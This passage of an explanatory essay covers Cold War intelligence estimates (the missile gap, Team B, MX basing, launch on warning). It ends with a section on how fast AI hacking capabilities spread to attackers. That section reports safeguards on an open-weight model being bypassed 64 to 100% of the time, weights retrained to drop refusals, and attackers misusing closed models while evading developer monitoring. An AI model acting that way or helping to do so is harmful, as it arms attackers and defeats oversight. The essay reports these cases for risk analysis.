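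The high projections came from the Air Force, which stood to gain from them because its own bombers were an obvious response to Soviet ones. The Soviet government also gained, at least for a while, from looking stronger than it was. The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's figures. Then U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet aircraft factories, CIA analysts studied their output, and by 1958 the estimated gap had mostly disappeared.

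During the same years, American intelligence underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force by more than half. These planes lacked the range to reach most of the United States and return. Analysts assumed that Moscow would want to fix this, and in 1954 they forecast a fleet of 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 to refuel them in flight. The Soviet Union acquired no more than about 70. Garthoff attributes both errors to the assumption that Soviet planners, like American ones, cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean. But the Soviet Union had American and allied bases all around its borders, within range of medium bombers.

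### The missile gap

Before 1957, American forecasts of the first Soviet ICBMs were quite accurate. Analysts expected a working force in 1960 or 1961, and the first few missiles were ready in 1961. But in August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within weeks analysts were expecting the force in 1958 or 1959, and in December they forecast 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

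Sputnik made the forecast much less accurate. It showed that Soviet engineers could build a large rocket, but not how many the government would order. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of their bulky first ICBM, the SS-6, and wait for a better one.

The Soviet Union almost stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch of 1958 and 1959. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the Soviet engineers had run into trouble. The Air Force thought they had finished and deployment was already under way. Neither explanation was absurd, and nobody had the photographs that would have settled the question.

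The agencies' estimates matched their interests fairly closely. The Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs, gave the highest figures. As late as June 1961 it forecast up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest figures. Theirs were closest to the truth, but that doesn't show that they were less self-interested. The CIA's figures were in between, nearer the high end. Outside the agencies, Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election.

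In a December 1960 footnote, the Air Force's intelligence chief described what amounts to an early window of vulnerability. He believed the United States was entering "a very critical twenty-four month period" in which the Soviet Union might sense an advantage and make the United States choose between war and retreat. The Cuban missile crisis came within those 24 months, but Garthoff attributes it to Soviet weakness in long-range weapons, and the Soviet Union backed down.

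In 1961, photographs from the new Corona satellites showed that the missile gap did not exist. The Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. The estimates still stayed somewhat too high for another year.

### Estimates that were too low

The first serious error of the nuclear age was underestimating how quickly the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. It tested one in August 1949, sooner than almost everyone had predicted, as von Hippel notes. Espionage was part of the reason, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that Soviet scientists could not have moved so quickly without secrets stolen from the American project. Forecasts that assume a rival must invent a technology itself will overestimate the time it needs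 if it can copy the technology instead.

American intelligence overcorrected within a year. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs it could use against the United States. According to Garthoff, the Soviets had no stockpile of usable bombs that year.

The pattern repeated after the missile gap. In March 1963, the U.S. Department of State's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* reported no sign that Moscow was trying to match, let alone exceed, American numbers of intercontinental weapons. The CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* projected "some hundreds" of Soviet ICBM launchers by the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had 1,371 by mid-1970, more than even the Air Force's dissenting 1964 estimate of 600 to 900. Forecasters kept raising their figures, but usually not by enough.

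The estimators reasoned that the Soviet Union wanted missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred in protected silos would be enough. This reasoning was sound but incomplete. The United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, and it was building more than 1,000 missiles. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why nobody concluded that Soviet leaders might want as many, for safety or prestige.

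The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* found that these underestimates were about as large as the overestimates of the 1950s in absolute terms, but much smaller as a share of the force. The 1957 forecast was too high by up to 496 missiles, or a factor of 125, while the top of the 1964 range was too low by 671 missiles, or a factor of about two. The first error would embarrass a forecaster more, but someone responsible for surviving an attack might worry more about the second.

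Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist whose 1958 article on surprise attack did much to start the argument about vulnerability, built a case on these underestimates in 1974. In *Foreign Policy*, he compared the Pentagon's yearly forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed and found that the forecasts were usually too low. Many people believed that the United States kept exaggerating the Soviet threat and then arming against its own exaggeration. Wohlstetter argued that they were generalizing from the missile gap and ignoring the decade after it.

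Critics replied that the result depended on which years and which weapons he counted. The criticism has some merit. Late in the same decade, American intelligence forecast as many as 7,000 Soviet launchers for antimissile interceptors, though only as a possibility, and a treaty later limited each side to 100. It also expected Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads several years too early. Launcher counts also leave out a great deal. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967 because it had found a better way to add warheads, and in 1980 it still led in warheads by 9,200 to 6,000.

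Wohlstetter was right that official forecasts in the 1960s underestimated the number of Soviet missile launchers, and his work usefully corrected the idea that intelligence agencies only ever exaggerate. But from 1978 to 1985, even the low end of the official forecasts of Soviet warheads was above the number deployed, so adding a margin to make up for the 1960s would have made those forecasts less accurate.

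### Team B

The underestimates were the main argument for Team B. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought the official estimates had understated the Soviet threat. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis." CIA director William Colby put it off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

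Three teams of outside experts then reread the same intelligence the agencies had used. Two studied technical questions, missile accuracy and air defense. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B," studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and Nitze sat on its advisory panel. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says the organizers "deliberately selected" members known to take a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, and gave them at most twelve weeks.

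Team B argued that the agencies relied too much on photographs and intercepted signals, which show weapons but not their purpose. It said analysts inferred the purpose by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a mistake its report calls "mirror-imaging." Americans considered nuclear war suicidal, so they took Soviet missiles to be a deterrent. Team B concluded from Soviet military writing and the scale of Soviet programs that Moscow meant to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It thought the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

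There was some truth in Team B's criticism that analysts were mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. In the 1950s analysts assumed that Soviet leaders would want American-style bombers, and in the 1960s that they would be content with what Americans thought sufficient. Garthoff writes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong, which is a little harsh, since his own chapter gives several examples of mirror-imaging.

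Team B expected more than twice as many Backfire bombers as the Soviet Union built, and a mobile antimissile system that never appeared. It criticized the intelligence agencies for expecting the mobile SS-16 missile to remain a small program, but the Soviet Union deployed none. It also denied that the civilian economy was holding back Soviet strategic forces, when Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. The CIA missed the slowdown too, until its analysts worked out in 1982 that spending had been growing by about 2% a year since 1976, rather than 4–5%.

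*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, accepts that outside review was legitimate and calls the technical teams' work constructive. But the committee thought that the choice of members for the objectives team had settled its conclusions in advance. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to argue with well-known and articulate opponents. Someone had also leaked the team's conclusions to the press. Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the official estimate gloomier.

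Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote the best defense of Team B. He argued that its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, so it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them. In 1962 one might equally have appointed a team of people who had doubted the missile gap. Committees drift toward consensus, so somebody has to attack the arguments they have grown comfortable with. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) makes a similar case and holds that some of the habits Team B criticized persist in American intelligence.

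This is a good reason to appoint such a team, but not to believe it. People chosen because they hold a view will probably report that view whatever they find in the files, so their report is more useful for its arguments than as a verdict. Moynihan also proposed a fair test, judging each line of argument by how well it had predicted and explained recent events. The official estimates had failed that test in the 1960s, and Team B failed it in the decade after 1976.

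It is less clear how much Team B changed the official estimates. The Senate committee rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had turned the 1976 estimate around "180 degrees." Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect, though it encouraged the military dissenters and made the CIA more guarded about Soviet aims. Podvig and von Hippel think it had more influence. Podvig writes that after 1976, analysts generally assumed that the Soviet missiles already in service were accurate to about 400 meters instead of 470. Soviet records give 650 to 700 meters, so this first revision moved the estimate further from the true figure. Garthoff attributes the second and more damaging revision to data from the 1977 flight tests rather than to Team B, and the dates support this.

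Team B probably influenced politics more than the official estimates. Several of the people who pressed for it were also organizing the Committee on the Present Danger, a group founded in 1976 to campaign against détente and the arms control talks. Nitze was a leading member, and others from the committee later took senior posts under President Reagan. By about 1985, when the political argument was mostly over, the official estimators had revised their accuracy figures and now expected the silos to become vulnerable in the early 1990s, which is close to what Podvig later found in the archive.

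### Where the errors came from

The bomber gap is the clearest case of analysts mistaking production capacity for a production plan. They assumed Soviet factories would build as many bombers as they could, but the Soviet government preferred missiles and chose to build fewer. Analysts made the same mistake about the missiles two years later.

The missile gap also shows how pessimism compounds when analysts assume the worst about each unknown. Suppose a forecast depends on when production starts, how many factories take part and how fast each one works, and an analyst gives each a value so pessimistic that there is only a 10% chance of something as bad or worse. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them turn out that badly is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Each assumption looks prudent, but a reader who sees only "up to 500" cannot tell how much pessimism went into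 it. Team B took this to an extreme with submarines. The agencies had found no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect American submarines without listening for them, and according to Garthoff, Team B regarded that lack of evidence as ominous. Intelligence cannot lower an estimate if analysts treat both evidence and its absence as signs of danger.

Team B is the main example of inferring intent from capability. It saw a large Soviet buildup, thought it larger than deterrence required, and concluded that Moscow wanted to be able to win a war. By that reasoning the United States wanted the same thing, since it had added 1,060 missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, about as many as the 1,050 the Soviet Union added between 1968 and 1972. Podvig's archival work points to more ordinary causes, including inertia and the need to keep rival missile designers satisfied. The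 underestimates of the 1960s came from the opposite inference, in which analysts first decided that Soviet leaders wanted a modest deterrent, then forecast the force that would suit it.

The fear for the silos came from judging one part of the American force instead of the whole. Team B had deliberately left American forces out of its report, except to give perspective on some Soviet programs. The official estimates mostly left them out too, partly because the military did not want the CIA comparing the two sides. When the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, put such comparisons into the estimates of 1979 and 1980, the heads of military intelligence objected that this was the Pentagon's job. His comparisons made Soviet forces look less capable. Team B, by contrast, complained that the agencies examined each Soviet weapon separately and so missed the cumulative effect. That complaint and the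 one about leaving out American forces were both reasonable, and an assessment of all the forces on both sides would have answered them.

Institutional interest is easiest to see in the missile gap, where the service with the most to gain gave the highest estimates. Officials with an interest in the result could also press for changes to an estimate. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to a passage in a draft estimate saying that the Soviet Union could not expect to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, deleted it, and the State Department's analysts put it back as a dissent. But most of the officers who gave high figures probably believed them. *America's Strategic Blunders* (Matthias 2001) traces their outlook to Pearl Harbor, which had taught them to watch for a surprise attack by any strong foreign power. Matthias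 was a CIA estimator for much of the period and thinks his own side was consistently right about Soviet intentions, so he is not neutral either.

The missile gap was an overestimate, but estimates of Soviet missiles were not too high for most of the 1960s, so the record doesn't support a rule that threats are always inflated. Overestimates could also do harm, because Soviet leaders might react to what the United States did about its fears, and a wrong forecast could then help create the threat it described. The estimators rarely considered this. Garthoff describes a common belief among them that guessing too low might bring disaster, while guessing too high would only mean buying too much insurance.

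Analysts corrected these errors by correctly interpreting photographs of factories and launch sites and evidence from flight tests, and seldom through argument between experts. Once satellites were in use, estimates for the next year or two were usually close, even when five-year forecasts were far off. A claim about weapons already in place therefore deserves much more confidence than a claim about a gap several years away, which can greatly overstate or understate the gap.

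## What did belief in these gaps do to the arms race?

Belief in these gaps made American weapons programs larger and more urgent, though several had started earlier. It helped justify missiles that could destroy Soviet silos and a plan to launch American missiles before an attack landed. Its effect on Soviet programs is harder to establish, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons for much of what it built.

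### The missile gap and the Minuteman

The American ICBM program predated the missile gap. The Air Force began it in August 1954, three years before Sputnik, and aimed to have a working weapon within six years. A decade after Sputnik, according to von Hippel, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and another 656 missiles on 41 submarines.

Fear of a missile gap probably sped up the Minuteman program, but it doesn't explain the final number of missiles. The Air Force began putting Minutemen in silos in October 1962, after satellite photographs had shown that the gap did not exist. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, describes a later Air Force request for 1,200 of them. The Air Force had a list of 600 urgent Soviet targets and assigned each an average of 1.67 missiles, to allow for failures. That comes to about 1,000 missiles, but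 the Air Force asked for more because it expected satellites to find more targets. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara decided that 1,000 was enough.

Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Belfield and Ruhl call the rush for ICBMs a "mistaken sprint," in which American experts raced a rival that was not rushing to build them. Their other example is the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. Most of the scientists who pushed for it feared a Nazi atomic bomb, but Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to start, given how little they knew, and accept that some mistaken sprints do no harm, but they argue that better intelligence could have delayed some terrible weapons.

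The argument is weaker for the ICBM than for the bomb, because the Soviet Union really was developing ICBMs and had more than 1,200 by 1970. A slower American program might have slowed the Soviet one, or it might have left the United States behind. But in both cases the work continued after the original reason for hurrying had gone. The United States tested its first atomic bomb two months after Germany surrendered, and it installed all 1,000 Minutemen after the missile gap had disappeared.

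By then the Soviet Union really was behind. In his lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera agrees with Garthoff that this weakness led to the Cuban missile crisis, and adds that Soviet leaders feared the United States would use its superiority to subjugate them.

### The MX and its 5,000 shelters

Nitze was already worried about American silos in 1970, when he discussed them with a State Department colleague. According to the National Security Archive, he saw three possible answers: develop an American first-strike capability, launch the missiles on warning of an attack, or give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. Relying on submarines would have removed the vulnerable targets, but the idea made little progress. As late as 1994, when Assistant Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter asked for a study of eliminating the ICBMs, a group of generals reprimanded him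 and he dropped the idea.

Instead, the Air Force developed a bigger ICBM, the MX. It began studying concepts for a new missile in fiscal year 1974, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Insuring Survivability*. Those studies began before Team B existed and well before the Soviet flight tests of 1977, so neither can have started the program. But Podvig writes that fear for the silos strongly influenced the decision to seek land-based missiles that could survive a Soviet attack and destroy Soviet silos in return.

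In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to hide 200 MX missiles among 5,000 shelters. Transporters would move the missiles between shelters on 8,000 miles of special roads, so that Soviet planners could not tell which shelters were occupied. To be sure of hitting every missile, they would have to attack every shelter. Even at one warhead each, that would take 5,000 warheads, or most of those on Soviet ICBMs in 1983. Attacking 200 missiles in ordinary silos would take only 400 warheads, at two per silo.

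The plan was clever but expensive. *The MX Weapon System*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, gives the Air Force's estimate as about $33 billion, or at least $56 billion with inflation, with the first missiles due in July 1986. The plan also had no natural stopping point, because the United States could add missiles, shelters or interceptors if the Soviet Union added warheads. GAO warned Congress in 1981 that nobody could predict the final size or cost.

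The forecasts of the time would have made this worse. In 1981 and 1982, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988, enough for two per shelter, assuming Moscow ignored the SALT II treaty's limits. According to Podvig, Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500 by the early 1980s and no further growth that decade. The United States could have built shelters to absorb warheads that the Soviet Union had no plans to build.

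Nevada and Utah, where the shelters were to go, rejected the plan. On October 2, 1981, President Reagan announced a new program of strategic weapons and warned that "a window of vulnerability is opening" (Reagan Library, 1981). The program, which Reagan recorded the same day in *Diary Entry* (1981), called for 100 MX missiles, with the first 36 in existing Minuteman and Titan silos and no multiple shelters. This was an odd remedy, because the complaint had been that missiles in silos were vulnerable. The United States eventually deployed 50 MX missiles, all in Minuteman silos, where they threatened Soviet missiles but lacked the protection the shelters were meant to provide.

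### Trident II and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The Congressional Research Service describes Reagan's program as trying several solutions at once, including new bombers, cruise missiles and the submarine-launched Trident II. A submarine at sea is very hard to find, so its missiles were already likely to survive. Trident II, which carried eight warheads on each missile, added the accuracy to destroy silos. That accuracy answered Nitze's fear that a president who had lost the ICBMs would be left with only weapons suited to destroying cities.

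In November 1982, the Reagan administration described its research on missile interceptors as a way to keep the ICBM force stable in the 1990s and as a hedge in case the Soviet Union broke out of the treaty limiting such defenses (Reagan Library, 1982). Four months later, Reagan proposed a much larger program to protect the whole country, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Podvig includes it among the programs that the window of vulnerability opened the way for. The connection is looser than for the MX, since protecting the silos did not require a shield over the entire country.

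Even an imperfect national missile shield could look threatening to Moscow. Interceptors that could not stop 1,400 missiles might stop many of the few hundred left after an American first strike. Missile defenses had already intensified the arms race once. The United States and the Soviet Union began developing them in the 1960s, and von Hippel writes that both then put multiple warheads on their missiles to be sure of overwhelming the other side's interceptors. A 1972 treaty limited the interceptors, but the multiple warheads remained and later made silos look vulnerable. By the end of the Cold War, each side had about 10,000 warheads on long-range ballistic missiles.

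### The view from Moscow

The 200 missiles in Carter's plan would have carried 2,000 warheads, enough to aim two at each of 1,000 Soviet silos. The plan was meant to counter a Soviet force of almost the same size, since Washington had feared an attack on 1,000 American silos by 210 missiles carrying 2,100 warheads.

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself secure leave another less secure. The best-known treatment of the idea is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when states find it hard to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. For example, a state may want an accurate missile only for retaliation, but the missile would work at least as well in a first strike, when the enemy's silos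 are still full.

The American options differed a great deal in this respect.

| Measure | Protects one's own missiles? | Threatens the rival's ability to retaliate? |
|---|---|---|
| Harder silos | Yes, until the rival's accuracy improves | Very little |
| Single-warhead missiles on trucks | Yes, if they stay hidden | Very little |
| MX in 5,000 shelters | Yes, if the rival has too few warheads | Yes |
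| MX in existing silos | No | Yes |
| Trident II on submarines | Yes | Yes |
| Interceptors around silos | Yes, if they work | Very little |
| Interceptors for the whole country | Partly | Yes |

Even measures that threaten very little carry some risk. Hidden missiles are harder to count, which makes treaties harder to check and allows the sort of guessing that produced the missile gap. To address this, the designers of the MX shelters included view ports for checking compliance, though GAO thought the ports were probably unnecessary.

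Von Hippel argues that the MX and Trident II created a window of vulnerability for silos in the Soviet Union and China, and that both countries responded by putting many of their ICBMs on mobile launchers. The Soviet Union was especially exposed because it kept so much of its force in silos. By 1990, according to the records Podvig used, 321 of its 1,398 ICBMs were on trucks or trains. Most of these were truck-mounted Topols, each carrying a single warhead accurate to 350–430 meters. The Topol was hard to find and posed little threat to American silos, so in this respect the Soviet response was less provocative than the American one.

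The arrival of the MX can't have started the Soviet mobile missile programs, which all began earlier. Soviet engineers had tried to design mobile ICBMs in the 1960s. They began work on one in 1969, on the Topol in 1977 and on a rail-based missile in 1979, and the Topol entered service a year before the MX. Soviet planners may have expected the MX, though, and existing American missiles were improving too. Podvig writes that the number of Soviet missiles able to survive an American strike would have fallen steadily after 1979, as the United States introduced more accurate missiles with bigger warheads. That would have been a good reason to persist with mobile launchers through years of technical trouble, whatever first inspired them.

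Podvig argues more broadly that domestic decisions drove the Soviet buildup. Soviet leaders settled its main outlines around 1970 in a bitter internal debate known as the "small civil war." They chose three new multiple-warhead missiles largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. The size of the force then depended on those choices more than on arms control, and apparently more than on anything Washington did. If this is right, American overreaction in the late 1970s wasted money and added dangers, but it provoked less Soviet arming than a simple action-and-reaction account implies.

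His evidence is good for the 1970s but less conclusive for the decades before and after. In the 1960s the Soviet Union went from four ICBMs to more than 1,000 while facing a large American lead, which looks a lot like a reaction. In 1983, more than a year after Reagan announced the MX and Trident II program, it decided to develop the missiles that finally had the accuracy American analysts had feared. The American response to an imaginary threat could have helped make it real, though the Soviet decision may simply have been the next step in a regular cycle of new models.

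### Launch on warning

The cheapest response to the fear was to be ready to launch existing missiles while Soviet warheads were still in flight. This is called launch on warning or launch under attack, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms the same way.

The scare of the late 1970s helped make launch on warning official, though the option already existed. Bruce Blair, who later became its best-known critic, practiced it about a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. A specific option for it entered the American war plan on October 1, 1979. Harold Brown, by then secretary of defense, had argued since 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive. His department said the option could not replace making the missiles less vulnerable.

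A week later William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House staff, wrote a memorandum urging his superior, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to have the option withdrawn. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that the sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the ICBMs was under way. He also thought the plan made little military sense, because many of the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos and their explosions could destroy the American warheads in any larger attack that followed. The memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski.

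Warning systems had a mixed record. A White House briefing paper from early in the Nixon administration reported that half of the initial warnings from one type of radar were false, while a new satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas replied, in effect, that two different systems would almost never make the same mistake at the same time. But the systems would have to avoid doing so for decades. If a satellite gives one false alarm a year and a radar wrongly confirms one in a thousand, the chance of at least one confirmed false alarm over 50 years is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. A president might still decide not to launch, but that is a lot of risk to accept for the sake of a quarter of the American force.

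The calculation also assumes that the two systems fail independently, but an error in a computer that handles reports from both could make them fail together. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes a night when Brzezinski received a phone call reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles on their way. He was about to call President Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when he learned that other sensors showed nothing. Someone had put a tape of a military exercise into a warning computer. Burr dates the call to 1980, but other accounts usually place the exercise tape in the false alarm of November 9, 1979, a month after Odom's memorandum, so the story may combine two incidents.

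The other sensors exposed the mistake in time, which supporters of the option could cite as evidence that the system worked. But it depended on people taking the time to check. Blair, quoted by von Hippel, reported that in the two most frightening false alarms the crews took eight minutes to cancel the warning instead of the three the rules allowed, and were fired. Missiles also couldn't be called back after a mistaken launch, as bombers can. Missiles in test flights carry explosive charges that can destroy them if they stray, but the Pentagon left these off the armed missiles in case an enemy learned the code that sets them off.

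The option might not even have worked against a real attack. A 1981 Pentagon study considered an attack that began with submarine-launched missiles aimed at American command centers. It found that those centers would be lost about three and a half minutes after the first missile broke the surface, too soon for any combination of systems and procedures to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order.

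The best argument for launch on warning is that it could deter an attack even if no one intended to use it, because Soviet planners only had to suspect that the silos might be empty by the time their warheads arrived. In 1975, RAND analysts recommended that the United States develop the technical ability but not announce a policy. They thought the ICBMs were not important enough to justify a commitment to launch on warning. A directive signed by Reagan similarly said the United States should not rely on launching on warning "in an irrevocable manner," while leaving Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do.

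That distinction is sensible but hard to maintain in a military organization that has to meet targets. General George Lee Butler, who led Strategic Command from 1992 to 1994, said its planners had become obsessed with destroying 80% of the enemy's nuclear forces. They could not guarantee this if the president waited for an attack to land, so they built procedures that strongly favored launching first. Even Nitze had seen the danger in 1970, when he called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis but predicted that Washington might be forced into it if its Minuteman missiles seemed even theoretically vulnerable.

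### Do states jump through windows?

Fear of a window can also lead directly to war. Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, argues that large shifts in relative power make war more likely, because a state that expects to grow weaker would rather fight now than later. It also has less reason to negotiate, since its rival may break its promises once it is stronger. The state's hurry gives diplomats less time to reach a settlement or give clear warnings. His cases include Germany's fear of Russia in 1914, the German and Japanese decisions to fight the United States in 1941, Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

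Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, lists what should make this motive stronger: a faster decline, greater inferiority at the end of it, a higher chance of war later, and a better chance of winning now at an acceptable cost. A very simple version captures the main point. If a war now would cost C₁, a war later would cost C₂, and the chance of that later war is p, then a state that cares only about these costs should fight now if

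C₁ < p × C₂

If a war would do 60 units of damage now and 100 later, fighting now makes sense only if the chance of the later war is above 60%. Between two countries with large nuclear arsenals, a war now might do 95 units of damage instead of 60, so the chance would have to be above 95%. Few leaders could honestly be that sure a war was coming. In 1912, Germany's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, thought he was: "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better."

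Van Evera describes windows as "common in perception, rare in reality," and quotes Bismarck's description of preventive war as suicide from fear of death. His theory also implies that if Soviet leaders had believed in the window, Reagan's 1981 announcement would have given them a reason to act sooner, before the new missiles arrived and ended their advantage. There is little sign that they believed in it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* called the thesis "exclusively Western" and said that no Soviet authority could be cited in support of it. Soviet officials were unlikely to reveal plans to exploit an American weakness, but their own test data gave them good reason to doubt that the window existed.

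Richard Ned Lebow, another political scientist, addressed the question directly in a 1984 article, "Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?" Levy points out that the article mostly compares states that already had a military advantage, so it provides less evidence about states that feared losing one. The difference matters because a strong state with nothing to fear can wait. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow later examined wars since 1648 and concluded that rising, great and dominant powers seldom fought mainly for security or material interest. They fought far more often over standing, meaning their rank and reputation among other states. He found no support for the theory that shifts in power between leading states and their challengers cause wars. Coding a war's main motive takes a lot of judgment, since leaders often have several motives and publicly give the most respectable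 one, but the result is a useful check on a theory built around selected cases.

In the early Cold War, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it was ahead. In 1961 it had about ten times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, and it expected that lead to shrink. But in a September 1963 briefing, President Kennedy heard an estimate that the Soviet response to an American first strike would cause 30 million American casualties. He concluded that such an attack was "not possible for us."

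Levy cites an estimate by Richard Betts, a scholar of surprise attack, that for most of the nuclear age the chance of preventive war, an attack on a rival who may become dangerous years from now, was "close to zero." Betts put the chance of preemption, an attack on a rival who seems about to strike, considerably higher. If he was right, the greater danger came during crises, when each government feared that the other was about to fire. Launch on warning increased that danger by leaving less time to find out whether the fear was justified.

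## How soon does a dangerous AI capability reach attackers?

AI hacking capabilities have recently taken about four to seven months to reach attackers through open-weight models. In most hacking tests from 2026, the best open-weight models trailed closed models, whose makers keep the parameters private, by that long. Some attackers can get the capabilities sooner by misusing a closed model, stealing one or building their own.

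If attackers can get a capability only from an open-weight model, A in the window formula is the time between a closed model first demonstrating the capability and an open-weight model matching it.

### How a capability spreads

Open-weight release is the route whose timing is easiest to establish, because it happens publicly on a specific day. On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3. The company said it would withhold the weights (the model's parameters) for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After that, anyone could download it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated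 tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing models. The exact figure hardly matters, though, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model not to refuse.

Downloading a model is free, but running a large one takes expensive hardware, so more attackers can use a released model as the cost of running it falls. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivaled, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, according to an August 2025 finding in *Open-weight models*, from the research institute Epoch AI. Johnson (2026) reports growing worry among security researchers about such cheaper models in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. In *AI can turn public security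 fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that by October 2026 they could use GLM-5.3 to attack a new version of Firefox for about $1,000, though they had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments.

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, which saves the follower much of the work of discovering how to produce them. Some researchers suspect that Z.ai made GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to thenote.app's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3, announced just two months after GLM-5.2, used the same base model, and that Z.ai credited all the gains to further training, much of it practice on tasks with automatic feedback. A follower can apparently become much better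 at hacking without training a new base model.

Attackers can misuse commercial access to a model with no lag, as long as they evade the developer's monitoring. Srsly Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. Thieves who stole a closed model's weights would escape the developer's monitoring. The developer might not notice or disclose such a theft, so no published estimate of the lag accounts for it.

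A state with strong AI developers can obtain a dangerous capability without an open-weight model or an account with an American AI company. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. The attribution is uncertain, and Booz Allen is a defense contractor with an interest in alarming its customers. Still, governments that can build such tools probably would not wait for a public model release.

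### How to measure a lag

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, testers give both the same tasks and find how much earlier a closed model reached the open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December Raschka's figure had risen to 93 days, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and none had. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for dating A, since attackers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro from the day of its release.

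Closed models improve in steps, so an open model's score usually falls between the scores of two closed models. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from 20 April, scored 151.6 on an index that combines many tests. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Raschka rounds up, comparing an open model with a closed model that scored at least as high. Rounding up to Gemini 3 Pro puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind, while rounding down to GPT-5 puts it more than eight months behind. Rounding up understates the lag, because Kimi K2.6 had not quite reached Gemini 3 Pro's level. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both closed models.

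### The British tests

The most detailed public comparison of open-weight and closed models' hacking skills is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI, a government body that has tracked these skills since 2023, compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

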